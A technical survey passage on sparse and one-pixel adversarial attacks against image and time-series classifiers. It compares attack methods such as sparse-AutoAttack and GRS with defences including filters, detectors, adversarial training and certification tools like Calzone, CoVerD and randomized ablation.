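The usual test of robustness to sparse changes is sparse-AutoAttack, which Zhong and Liu describe alongside sparse-PGD. It runs the unprojected version of sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds, and each later attack runs only on the images that earlier ones didn't break. If computing a gradient takes as much computation as two runs of the network, each version of sparse-PGD takes the equivalent of up to 30,000 runs per image and Sparse-RS takes up to 10,000, for a total of up to 70,000.

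Combining the attacks helps because they fail on different networks. With a budget of 20 pixels on a CIFAR-10 network trained on sparse attacks, both versions of sparse-PGD left at least 80% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 61.4%. With a budget of 50 pixels on the ImageNet transformer XCiT, the projected version of sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS by about ten percentage points.

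Sparse-RS struggles on large images because it picks pixels at random from 50,176 positions and then guesses their colours. Zhong and Liu attribute sparse-PGD's failures to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't lead to the damaging changes, and say the non-convex budget makes this worse. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead attributes them to sparse-PGD accepting every step, even one that makes the network's correct answer more secure. To test this, the researchers made a different gradient-based search, which normally rejects such steps, accept every step. Robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points in five CIFAR-10 tests. Since the search still used the gradient to propose its steps, this is strong evidence that the acceptance rule matters.

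The ensemble doesn't include σ-zero, whose apparent strength depends on whether the budget counts colour values or pixels. When Cinà and colleagues set the budgets in colour values, σ-zero beat sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons. When the later paper set the budget at 20 pixels, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images correctly classified on nine CIFAR-10 networks, while sparse-AutoAttack left 5% to 14%. The two tests used different networks and numbers of steps, but σ-zero also does nothing to concentrate its changes in a few pixels, because it counts three changed colour values the same whether they are in one pixel or three. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* avoids this problem by applying a smooth count to groups of values, such as the three colours of a pixel.

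### Gradient-guided Random Search

The search used in that test of the acceptance rule is Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced. It combines the swaps of Sparse-RS with proposals based on the gradient:

1. Change k random pixels to random colours, run the network and compute the gradient.
2. Score each unchanged pixel by how far the gradient predicts the margin would fall if the pixel took its best extreme colour. Score each changed pixel by how much its current change seems to contribute.
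3. Draw some unchanged pixels to add, favouring high scores, and the same number of changed pixels to drop, favouring small contributions. Skip any pixel already proposed since the last accepted swap.
4. Set each added pixel to the extreme colour indicated by the signs of its gradient, and restore the dropped pixels.
5. Run the network. Accept the swap only if the loss shows an improvement, then use the gradient at the new image. Otherwise keep the old image and its gradient.
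6. Repeat until the network makes an error or the search has taken 10,000 steps. The number of pixels swapped starts at 80% of k and halves in stages.

The attack draws pixels at random in step 3 because the gradient's ranking is unreliable. It converts each pixel's score to z, the number of standard deviations the score is above the average, and draws pixels to add with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T = 4. A pixel whose score is two standard deviations above the average is then about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. With T = 1 it would be 7.4 times as likely.

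A low T is risky when a few scores are extreme, as they are on many ImageNet networks. With T = 1, a pixel 20 standard deviations above the average would be almost 500 million times as likely to be drawn as an average one, so the search would keep drawing the same few pixels. In trials on two ImageNet networks, setting T to 1 for added pixels raised robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

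GRS uses T = 1 when dropping pixels because the gradient is much better at identifying changes that contribute little. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist dense attacks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping a pixel, but only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one.

The rule against repeating proposals matters most on difficult networks. Removing it raised robust accuracy by four points on a CIFAR-10 network trained on sparse attacks. Choosing colours at random instead of by the gradient's signs weakened an earlier version of GRS by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

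### Results and cost

The tests of GRS covered 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, spanning 12 networks, and five ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels. In 17 of these 18 settings, robust accuracy under GRS was at most one point higher than under sparse-AutoAttack, and GRS was at least as strong as the best of that ensemble's three attacks. It was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight settings and significantly weaker in one.

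The table shows robust accuracy in six of the settings, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. An L2 attack is a dense attack that limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

| Network | Pixels allowed | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
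| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on sparse attacks | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, normal training | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was significantly weaker on the CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 attacks. It also did worse than the ensemble on the normally trained ImageNet network when the budget rose to 100 pixels.

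GRS uses the equivalent of at most 30,000 runs per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 it took between 138 and 166 seconds per 1,000 images and was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the ensemble's attacks. But that comparison ran all three attacks on every image, whereas in normal use the ensemble saves time by skipping images it has already attacked successfully. GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when the attacker sees only the network's scores.

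Neither test finds every vulnerable image. On XCiT, GRS left 26.4% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 28.4%, but only 23.4% were still correctly classified under both. All these robust accuracies are therefore upper limits, which a better search could lower.

### Attacks on groups of pixels

Tests that change pixels in groups show that these limits can be far too high. Zhong and Liu used sparse-AutoAttack on one of their CIFAR-10 networks, which had been trained on sparse attacks. Robust accuracy was 61.7% when the attack could change any 20 pixels, but 46.7% when it could change only two 3 × 3 squares, which cover at most 18 pixels.

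Two such squares contain at most 18 pixels, so the attack that could choose any 20 pixels could have made every change that the attack with squares made. It must therefore have missed successful changes on at least 15% of the images. The gap was larger on a network for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Robust accuracy was 61.2% when the attack could change any 200 pixels, but 10.0% when it had to change two 10 × 10 squares, which contain at most 200 pixels.

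The squares may work better partly because there are far fewer of them to search. A CIFAR-10 image has 900 positions for a 3 × 3 square, which gives about 405,000 pairs of squares, compared with 5.5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels. Another possible reason is that the networks were trained against scattered changes, not squares. Whatever the reason, a network can look robust to sparse changes mainly because the attack's search is poor.

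### More pixels and larger images

Vulnerability rises steeply with the number of pixels an attack may change. The table gives robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack. A dash means that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports no test at that budget.

| Network | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 5.7% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
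| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 44.3% | 23.6% | 6.3% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 59.7% | 31.3% | 4.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet, normal training | – | – | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer | – | – | 46.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% |

Larger images appear safer if one counts the pixels changed, but not if one measures the share of the image changed. Changing ten pixels makes the normally trained network misclassify nearly every CIFAR-10 image, while the ImageNet network still classifies 17.6% of photographs correctly after 20 pixels are changed. But ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 20 are 0.04% of a 224 × 224 photograph. The ImageNet network also chooses among 1,000 classes instead of ten and makes some errors without any attack, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

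The number of pixels needed also depends on the task. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian, so an attacker has to change thousands of labels instead of one. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) attacked four segmentation networks, seeing only the labels they returned, and changed between 2.2% and 4.0% of the pixels. In one test on street scenes, changing 3.3% of the pixels cut the average overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0.80 to 0.10.

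### What a 20-pixel test implies about one pixel

An attack allowed to change up to 20 pixels is also allowed to change just one, so if no such attack can fool a network on some image, no one-pixel attack can either. But a 20-pixel search can miss changes that would fool the network, as the tests with squares show, so a failed search doesn't rule out a successful one-pixel attack.

A network's failure under a 20-pixel attack is even weaker evidence about one-pixel attacks. Suppose an image's margin is 2, and 30 of its pixels can each lower the margin by 0.2. If the effects add up, changing 11 of these pixels causes an error, but changing only one leaves a margin of 1.8. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network in the table classified almost no images correctly after ten-pixel attacks and 20.6% after three-pixel attacks. By contrast, the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues failed on about two-thirds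 of clean CIFAR-10 images, though it was tested on older networks and used a different search.

A test with a large budget can also hide differences between networks. With 20 pixels, the two CIFAR-10 networks trained on dense attacks had nearly the same robust accuracy, 6.3% and 4.7%. With five pixels, their robust accuracies were 15 percentage points apart, and the gap at one pixel could differ from both.

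GRS and Sparse-RS also lose much of their advantage when k = 1, because the attacker can't build up an attack from several small improvements. Small images can be tested directly with little computation. Trying every position and extreme colour on a CIFAR-10 image takes about a quarter as much computation as a full GRS search.

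## Filters, detectors and training against isolated changes

A single-entry attack usually has to change its entry a lot, so the new value tends to stand out from its neighbours. Su and colleagues' attacks on the Kaggle images changed the altered pixel's colour channels by about half their range on average. A defender can look for such a value and either replace it or reject the whole input, or can train the network to be less sensitive to such values.

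### Median filters

A 3 × 3 median filter replaces every pixel with the median of the nine values in the square around it. Suppose the rows of a greyscale patch are (52, 55, 54), (53, 250, 56) and (51, 54, 57), and an attacker has raised the middle pixel from 55 to 250. In order, the nine values are 51, 52, 53, 54, 54, 55, 56, 57 and 250. The fifth is 54, so the filter sets the middle pixel to 54, as it would have done without the attack. Averaging the nine values would give about 76, because a single extreme value can change an average a lot.

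The filter also removes real details. If the 250 comes from a star in a night sky or a speck of calcium in a mammogram, the output is still 54. A bright line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine positions, so it disappears too. In a 32 × 32 photograph, a bird's leg or a ship's mast may be only one pixel wide.

A median filter also relies on neighbouring values being similar. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) studied a classifier of faults in industrial processes. If an input lists a temperature next to a pressure, there is no reason to expect the two values to be similar, and a median across them would be meaningless.

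### The Hampel filter for a series

In a time series, the neighbours of a value are the ones just before and after it. The Hampel filter, a standard tool for cleaning data, takes a window around each value xᵢ and finds the window's median m. It then finds the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the window's values from m. It replaces xᵢ with m if

|xᵢ − m| > 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

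The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, so the rule removes values more than about three standard deviations from the median.

For example, seven daily price changes, in dollars, might be 1, −2, 2, 12, 0, −1 and 1. The median is 1, and the distances from it are 0, 3, 1, 11, 1, 2 and 0. The MAD is therefore 1 and the limit is 4.4. The fourth value is 11 away from the median, so the filter replaces it with 1. A rule based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation would miss this value, because the spike raises the standard deviation to 4.7 and the limit to 14.

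If the $12 rise was a real reaction to company news, the filter removes the most important event of the week. Filtering the prices before taking differences avoids this. A lasting jump survives a centred seven-day filter because the jump day and the three days after it form a majority of the window. A one-day error is still removed. The drawback is a three-day delay, because the filter needs the later prices.

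Even on price changes, the filter might miss much of the single-value attack on Google shares, which shifted one daily change by up to two standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, a shift of two standard deviations exceeds the filter's limit of three only when the original change was already more than one standard deviation in the same direction, which happens on about 16% of days. Real price changes have extreme values more often, which inflate the standard deviation but hardly affect the MAD, so the filter would probably catch more than 16% of such shifts.

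### A median filter against real one-pixel attacks

In *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt tested a 3 × 3 median filter on the three network designs that Su and colleagues had attacked. They ran an untargeted one-pixel attack on 1,000 images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, then filtered the images that had fooled each network. They also tried adding slight random noise to every pixel instead of filtering.

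| Network | Correct before attack | Fooled by attack | Restored by median filter | Restored by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 801 | 358 | 203 (57%) | 160 (45%) |
| Network in Network | 854 | 382 | 242 (63%) | 133 (35%) |
| VGG16 | 815 | 527 | 364 (69%) | 182 (35%) |

The attack fooled the networks on 45% to 65% of the images they had classified correctly, while Su and colleagues reported 23% to 35% on the same test set. The newer search could make about 40,000 queries per image instead of 15,000, and the networks were retrained versions, so either difference could explain the higher rates.

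Arvidsson and colleagues report that the filter removed the altered pixel in every case, yet 31% to 43% of the attacked images stayed misclassified. The filter's blurring is the likely cause. A filtered attacked image is nearly identical to the filtered original, so the network would probably have misclassified most of these images after filtering even without the attack.

They didn't measure the filter's effect on clean images, but they noticed that when an attack failed, the defences sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Their overall figures leave out these errors. For the all-convolutional network, they report that 64.6% of images were correctly classified after the attack and the filter, including 443 images on which the attack had failed. If the filter made the network misclassify one in ten of those, the figure would drop to about 60%.

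The best result came from an all-convolutional network trained on rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the images. With the filter, the attack still fooled it on 83 of the 1,000 images, or 9.9% of those it had originally classified correctly. Arvidsson and colleagues suggest training on filtered images, which might reduce the harm from blurring.

### Repairing only the suspicious pixels

Other defences try to leave most of the image unchanged. Arvidsson and colleagues describe one that compares each pixel with its neighbours and replaces it only if the difference is too large. Its developers reported protection rates of 90% to 92% against attacks on 1 to 15 pixels.

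The Patch Selection Denoiser uses a neural network to denoise the image. The network is trained with Noise2Noise, a method that needs no clean images. It receives one noisy copy of a picture and learns to predict another. Since the noise in the second copy is unpredictable, the best prediction is the picture underneath. The defence then compares the denoised image with the input image, patch by patch, and replaces only the patches where enough pixels differ sharply.

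On CIFAR-10, this defence reportedly stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks. Reviewers disagree about its side effects. Arvidsson and colleagues say it degrades images because it applies patches whether or not it has detected an attack. Morshed and colleagues list altered clean images as a limitation but, in the same table row, credit the method with preserving clean images.

Husnoo and Anwar (2021), in *Do not get fooled*, treat the problem as one of separating an image into two layers. Their defence uses robust principal component analysis, which in its standard form splits a table of pixel values D into L + S by minimising

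‖L‖* + λ · ‖S‖₁

The first term is small when the rows of L are combinations of a few basic patterns, and the second is the total size of the values in S. Suppose three rows of an image should all be (10, 20, 30), but an attacker has changed the last to (10, 200, 30). The natural split puts three identical rows in L and a single value of 180 in S, and L is the repaired image. The accelerated proximal gradient algorithm finds the split.

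λ sets the penalty for putting a value in S. If it is too high, the altered pixel stays in the image, and if it is too low, genuine details move into S and disappear. Morshed and colleagues report 98.7% recovery accuracy for this defence, which its developers tested on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but say that λ needs manual tuning. The best value was 0.5. Like a median filter, this method still couldn't distinguish an attacked image from one with a genuine bright dot.

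### Detecting an altered image

A detector only has to flag a suspicious image so that a person can check it, without recovering the right answer. Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022) developed one for medical images in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*. It uses a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder that adds some randomness to its compressed version of the input. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should rebuild tissue well but a stray yellow pixel badly, leaving a large error at that pixel.

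How well the detector picks up a single changed pixel depends heavily on how it adds up the errors. Suppose a greyscale image has 4,096 pixels, each with a rebuilding error of 0.02, and an attack raises one error to 0.8. The sum rises by only 1%, from 81.9 to 82.7. But if the detector raises each error to the fourth power, adds them up and takes the fourth root, the total rises from 0.16 to 0.80. Both calculations are versions of the Minkowski distance, which Morshed and colleagues list among their study's methods. They report that the detector flags attacks accurately but also produces false alarms.

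Such a detector works only on the kind of images it was trained on. *An approach to detecting l0 optimized attacks on image processing neural networks* criticises this dependence and proposes a statistical test of the pixels that does not depend on a particular dataset or model.

*Efficient Detection of Pixel-Level Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes ADNet, a network that learns to recognise images with one to five altered pixels. According to Arvidsson and colleagues, it was over 90% accurate on three datasets in which half the images had been attacked. Attacks are presumably much rarer in practice. If one image in 1,000 is attacked and a detector is right 90% of the time on both attacked and clean images, more than 99% of its alarms are false.

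Another detector, part of a system called OPA2D, runs its own attack on every incoming image. An image that has already been attacked tends to return to its original class, probably because it lies just across the boundary from that class. Arvidsson and colleagues cite detection rates of up to 100%. Clean images near a boundary would also change class easily, so the false alarm rate on such images matters as much as the detection rate.

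### Testing a batch of images at once

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, look for attacks in a batch of images instead of judging each image alone. Their test compares the batch with a set of images known to be clean:

1. Run both groups through the network and record its features, the numbers in its second-to-last layer.
2. Measure how widely the features spread in each group.
3. Add slight random noise to each image several times, and measure how the features vary.
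4. Combine the differences between the groups into one score.
5. Shuffle the images between the groups many times and recalculate the score each time. Raise an alarm if the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The last step limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches, but a service that checks 1,000 batches a day could still get up to 50 false alarms daily. A harmless change in the images, such as one caused by a new camera, could also set off the test.

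Zhou and colleagues used sparse-PGD to change 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per CIFAR-10 image, and USAD detected essentially every attacked batch. They didn't test one-pixel attacks. Detection is much harder when only some images in a batch are attacked. In tests with dense attacks on batches of 50, USAD detected the attack 90% of the time when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% of the time when 20% were. They estimate that halving the share of attacked images means the test needs about four times as many images. A single altered X-ray among 49 ordinary ones would very probably go undetected.

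### Comparing forecasts from parts of a series

In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a detector for time-series language models, which are large forecasting models that accept series of any length. The detector splits a series into shorter ones, for example one with the odd-numbered values and one with the even-numbered values. It then runs the model on each part and flags the series if the forecasts differ too much.

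The defender sets the threshold using only clean data. With 1,000 clean series and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-lowest similarity score, so ten clean series fall below it.

Ma and colleagues report strong results on three models and three energy datasets. Their attacks changed 40% of the time steps, and the detector relies on such a perturbation no longer working when part of it is missing. The method could also suit single-value attacks well, for a different reason, but that needs testing. In an odd–even split, a single altered value lands in only one of the two parts, so one forecast comes from clean data and the other from altered data. With five random samples that each contain 60% of the values, the chance that some samples include the altered value and others don't is about 91%.

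### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network itself. At each step, an attack alters the training images, and the network learns to classify the altered versions correctly. For sparse attacks, the aim is to find parameters θ that minimise the average of

max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ to at most k pixels

where J is the loss. Two networks that Zhong and Liu trained with sparse-PGD are common test cases. One, called sAT, used only this loss. The other, sTRADES, used a version that also asks for correct answers on the clean images and penalises the network when its outputs on the clean and altered images differ.

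*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that these networks classified 75% to 84% of images correctly under sparse-PGD, but only 35% to 61% under Sparse-RS. Part of the apparent robustness therefore came from gradients that misdirected the attack used in training. Setting a pixel to the colour indicated by the gradient helped the attack less often than setting it to a random extreme colour. Even so, 35% to 61% is far above the robust accuracy of networks trained on dense attacks, which is about 5% to 6% when an attack can change 20 pixels.

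A network can't be more accurate under attack than without one, so both networks must classify at least 75% of clean images correctly. A good normally trained CIFAR-10 network gets about 95%, so the loss in clean accuracy is at most around 20 points. Some loss is expected, because a network that gives the same answer whatever happens to any 20 pixels can't use a real detail that small.

Training against dense attacks helps when the attacker can change only a few pixels. In the five-pixel tests described earlier, networks trained this way were far more robust than a normally trained one, and L2 training worked better than L-infinity training. The size of the budgets helps explain why. A common L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows each colour channel to change by 74 units out of 255 if the whole budget goes to one pixel, while a common L-infinity budget allows only 8. L2 training can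 therefore include fairly large changes to single pixels, though smaller than those Su and colleagues typically needed.

The nearest evidence for one-pixel attacks comes from training with random noise instead of dense attacks. Arvidsson and colleagues added images with slight noise on every pixel to the training set. The share of correctly classified images that the attack could change fell from 45% to 32% for Network in Network and from 65% to 53% for VGG16, with no real loss of clean accuracy. But the all-convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, and the attack still succeeded on 44% of the images the network classified correctly. Each network was trained only once, so it's hard to know which result is typical.

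### Attackers who know about the defence

The main objection to many of these results is that the attacker didn't know about the defence. Arvidsson and colleagues, for example, attacked the unprotected network and applied the filter afterwards. A better-informed attacker would treat the filter and the network as one system and search for a pixel that still causes a misclassification after filtering. Differential evolution needs only the final scores, so it could run this search unchanged.

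The filter would still restrict this attacker. Changing one pixel can move the median of each surrounding square no further than the next value in order. In the smooth patch above, that is a change of one unit. But at the corner of a bright object, a square may contain four pixels of 200 and five of 50. The median is 50, and brightening one dark pixel makes it 200. An attacker who can change five pixels in a square can set its median to any value. It is easy to measure how often one pixel is enough to fool a filtered network, since the original attacks on all nine networks took about 35 hours on one graphics card.

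Zhou and colleagues evaluated the detector against an informed attacker, who tried to fool the network while keeping the detector's score low. With batches of ten, a version of the detector that measured only the spread of features went from catching every batch to catching 19%. The full detector's rate fell to 82%, but recovered to nearly 100% with batches of 20. These attacks were dense, so an informed sparse attacker might do better or worse.

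Ma and colleagues also tested informed attackers, and they rely on the random choice of samples to make the detector hard to anticipate. But their usual similarity measure, the Pearson correlation, ignores differences in level, so forecasts of (10, 12, 11) and (15, 17, 16) count as perfectly similar. An attacker who changed one value to raise the whole forecast without altering its shape might therefore escape detection, no matter how the defender drew the samples.

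## Proofs that a few entries cannot change the answer

A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer for a given input. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because the search may have missed a change that works.

### Checking one position at a time

Certificates are easiest to get for single-entry changes, because a verifier can check each position separately. An MNIST digit has 784 grey pixels. If each has 256 possible levels, there are 199,920 single-pixel changes, and running the network on all of them proves whether any of them changes its answer. But a colour pixel has 16.8 million possible colours, and a real-valued entry in a series has infinitely many possible values. In those cases a verifier has to check a range of values at once.

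It does so by calculating the lowest value the margin could take. Suppose the margin depends on the brightness v of one pixel, between 0 and 1, as follows:

m = 0.5 + max(0, v) − max(0, v − 0.2)

The second term lies between 0 and 1 and the third between 0 and 0.8, so the margin can't be lower than 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the pixel is safe. The true minimum is 0.5. The bound is lower because it combines the lowest value of the second term with the highest value of the third, and these can't occur at the same brightness.

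Splitting the range of v in half solves the problem. For v between 0 and 0.5, the margin is at least 0.5 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.2. For v between 0.5 and 1, it is at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The margin is positive in both halves, so no value of this pixel can cause an error. If the same calculation gives a positive margin for every pixel, the image is certified against any single-pixel change.

Many networks consist only of weighted sums and steps that replace negative numbers with zero. In such a network, the margin changes along connected straight segments as one grey pixel goes from black to white. The margin is therefore lowest at one end of the range or at a bend, and a verifier can find the exact minimum by checking those points.

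Calzone, a verifier that Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, gives exact answers for small networks. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) compares Calzone's one-pixel results with those of a faster method that bounds the changes at all positions together. The table shows how many of the first 100 test images each method proved safe.

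| Images and network | Correctly classified | Proved safe, all positions together | Proved safe by Calzone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 99 | 94 | 97 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 98 | 36 | 95 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 97 | 0 | 94 |
| Clothing, small convolutional | 83 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 0 | 61 |

The faster method replaces the network with a linear approximation that must hold for a change at any position. This requirement makes the approximation so loose that the method proves nothing on the last three networks.

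Calzone's results are exact, unlike the success rate of an attack. On the CIFAR-10 network, changing one pixel can alter the answer on nine of the 70 correctly classified images, or 13%. Su and colleagues reported higher success rates on clean images, but the results aren't directly comparable because the network Calzone checked had been trained on dense attacks and was much less accurate.

### Checking pixels in groups

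Even for a single-pixel budget, a verifier can check pixels in groups. If a network's answer stays the same whatever values the 28 pixels in one row of a digit image take, no single pixel in that row can change it. Checking 28 rows could therefore replace checking 784 pixels. If a row fails, the verifier can split it and check the parts.

With larger budgets, groups become essential. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from 784, and each choice must lie entirely within at least one group. A collection of groups with this property is called a covering design. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but these seven groups of three cover them all:

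{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

If the network is safe whatever values the three pixels in each group take, it is safe from every two-pixel change. Larger groups reduce the number of checks further. A group of 80 pixels contains about 24 million sets of five, so covering all 2.4 trillion sets takes at least a little over 100,000 groups, and more in practice because some sets fall in more than one group.

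Calzone uses this idea as follows:

1. Sample groups of different sizes, and measure how often the network is provably safe on them and how long each check takes.
2. Choose the group sizes that should give the shortest total time.
3. Cover the image with groups of the chosen size, and check each one.
4. When a check fails, cover that group with smaller groups and check those.
5. If a group has shrunk to the size of the budget and still fails, use an exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds an image that fools the network.

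Calzone could check attacks that change up to five pixels. It typically took a few minutes per image, and a few hours in the hardest cases. An exact solver alone was too slow even for three pixels.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a successor, CoVerD, which allows groups of different sizes in the same covering. CoVerD predicts how long each of several coverings would take without building them all. It extended the budget to six pixels.

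Both tools let every pixel in a group change at once, although the attacker can change only a few. Suppose each pixel in a group of 80 can lower the margin by 0.1. Changing all 80 lowers it by 8, but an attacker limited to five pixels can lower it by only 0.5. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore add up only the largest contributions, up to the number of pixels the attacker may change. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, with eight graphics processors and a limit of five hours per image.

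The set of permitted changes is not convex, which hampers gradient attacks but not the verifier. A linear function has the same minimum over a non-convex set as over the smallest convex set that contains it, so the verifier approximates only the network and handles the permitted changes exactly.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. If an attacker can change five pixels, the tool can try to prove that no damaging set of five includes pixel 1. A successful proof rules out about 15 billion sets at once. If the proof fails, the tool tries again with only the sets that also include a chosen second pixel. Quick trials on each image determine whether the tool starts this way, with groups, or with a mixture of the two.

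FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases on 11 networks safe against changes to up to five pixels. The improved CoVerD proved 375, and the original CoVerD proved 100. All three tools had 30 minutes per case. Earlier tests of CoVerD allowed five hours, so both versions would probably have proved more cases with that limit.

The 740 cases exclude images on which an attack had already succeeded, so 641 out of 740 is not a robust accuracy. Combining the attack results with the proofs does give a range for the robust accuracy, which the table shows for two networks tested on 100 images each.

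| Result with five pixels | Digits, small fully connected network | Clothing, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before attack | 99 | 86 |
| Fooled by a known attack | 26 | 32 |
| Proved safe | 70 | 32 |
| Undecided | 3 | 22 |
| Robust accuracy | 70% to 73% | 32% to 54% |

The robust accuracy of the digit network, which was trained to resist sparse changes, is known to within three points. The clothing network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 32% to 54%, and a report that gave only the attack's result would list it as 54%.

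Exact verification still works only for small networks. When up to six pixels could change, FocusBranch proved 57% of the remaining cases safe. Its largest network had 34,688 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten images, allowing up to three pixels to change. They also tested ten CIFAR-10 images with the same limit. The network classified nine correctly, attacks had changed its answer on four of these, and FocusBranch proved four of the other five safe.

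A window of 30 values should be much easier to verify, because it has only 142,506 sets of five entries. The share-price network that Gallagher and colleagues attacked is also small. To verify it, someone would have to set a limit on how far each value may move, because price changes, unlike pixel brightness, have no natural maximum.

### Hiding most of the entries

A different approach is to build a classifier that is easier to certify. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) does this by showing a network only a few randomly chosen pixels at a time. The network classifies many such partial images, and the final answer is the class it predicts most often.

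Suppose each partial image keeps r of the d pixels and hides the rest, so a given pixel is visible with probability r/d. If an attacker changes one pixel, the partial images that hide it stay the same, and so do the network's answers to them. The attack can therefore change the answer on at most a fraction r/d of the partial images, so the probability of any class moves by at most r/d.

With 45 of 784 pixels kept, this share is 5.7%. A class that the network outputs with probability above 55.7% therefore stays above 50% after any one-pixel change, so no other class can overtake it. This holds however large the change is and however the network works.

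For an attacker who may change k pixels, the maximum shift is the probability that at least one of them is visible:

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The class is safe if its probability is above 50% + Δ. The table shows the result for 45 visible pixels out of 784.

| Pixels changed | Chance that at least one is visible | Probability the class needs |
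|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | Impossible |

With these settings, the simple majority rule can't certify an image against 12 changed pixels, however good the network is.

Nobody can run the network on every possible choice of 45 pixels, so Levine and Feizi estimate the probabilities from samples. They use 1,000 partial images to identify the most common class, then 10,000 new ones to estimate its probability. They certify the image only if the 95% lower confidence bound on that probability is above the required level. If 5,700 of the 10,000 partial images give that class, the estimate is 57% and the lower bound is about 56.2%, which is enough to certify the image against a change to one pixel. With 5,600, the lower bound is about 55.2%, so they cannot certify the image, although it may well be safe.

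Each certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. When Levine and Feizi took ten times as many samples and required 99.9% confidence, the median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

Hiding pixels also makes the classifier less accurate, as the table shows. The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

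| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

A defense against only one-pixel attacks could keep more pixels visible. With 100 of a digit image's 784 pixels visible, a class needs a probability of 62.8% to be safe from a one-pixel change, and accuracy rises to 98.8%.

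The certificates are also conservative. On a sample of 275 digits, an attack on the classifier that keeps 45 pixels had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, while the median certificate was 8. The true limit lies between these figures, because the attack may have missed smaller changes and the certificate is calculated for the worst possible classification of every partial image that shows an altered pixel.

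Randomised ablation is less attractive for a window of 30 values. If the network receives ten values at a time, a single altered value is included a third of the time, so a class needs a probability above 83.3%. With only three values included, the requirement falls to 60%. A program could run all 4,060 possible choices of three values and avoid sampling error, but three daily price changes may carry very little information.

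### Giving each part of a model its own entries

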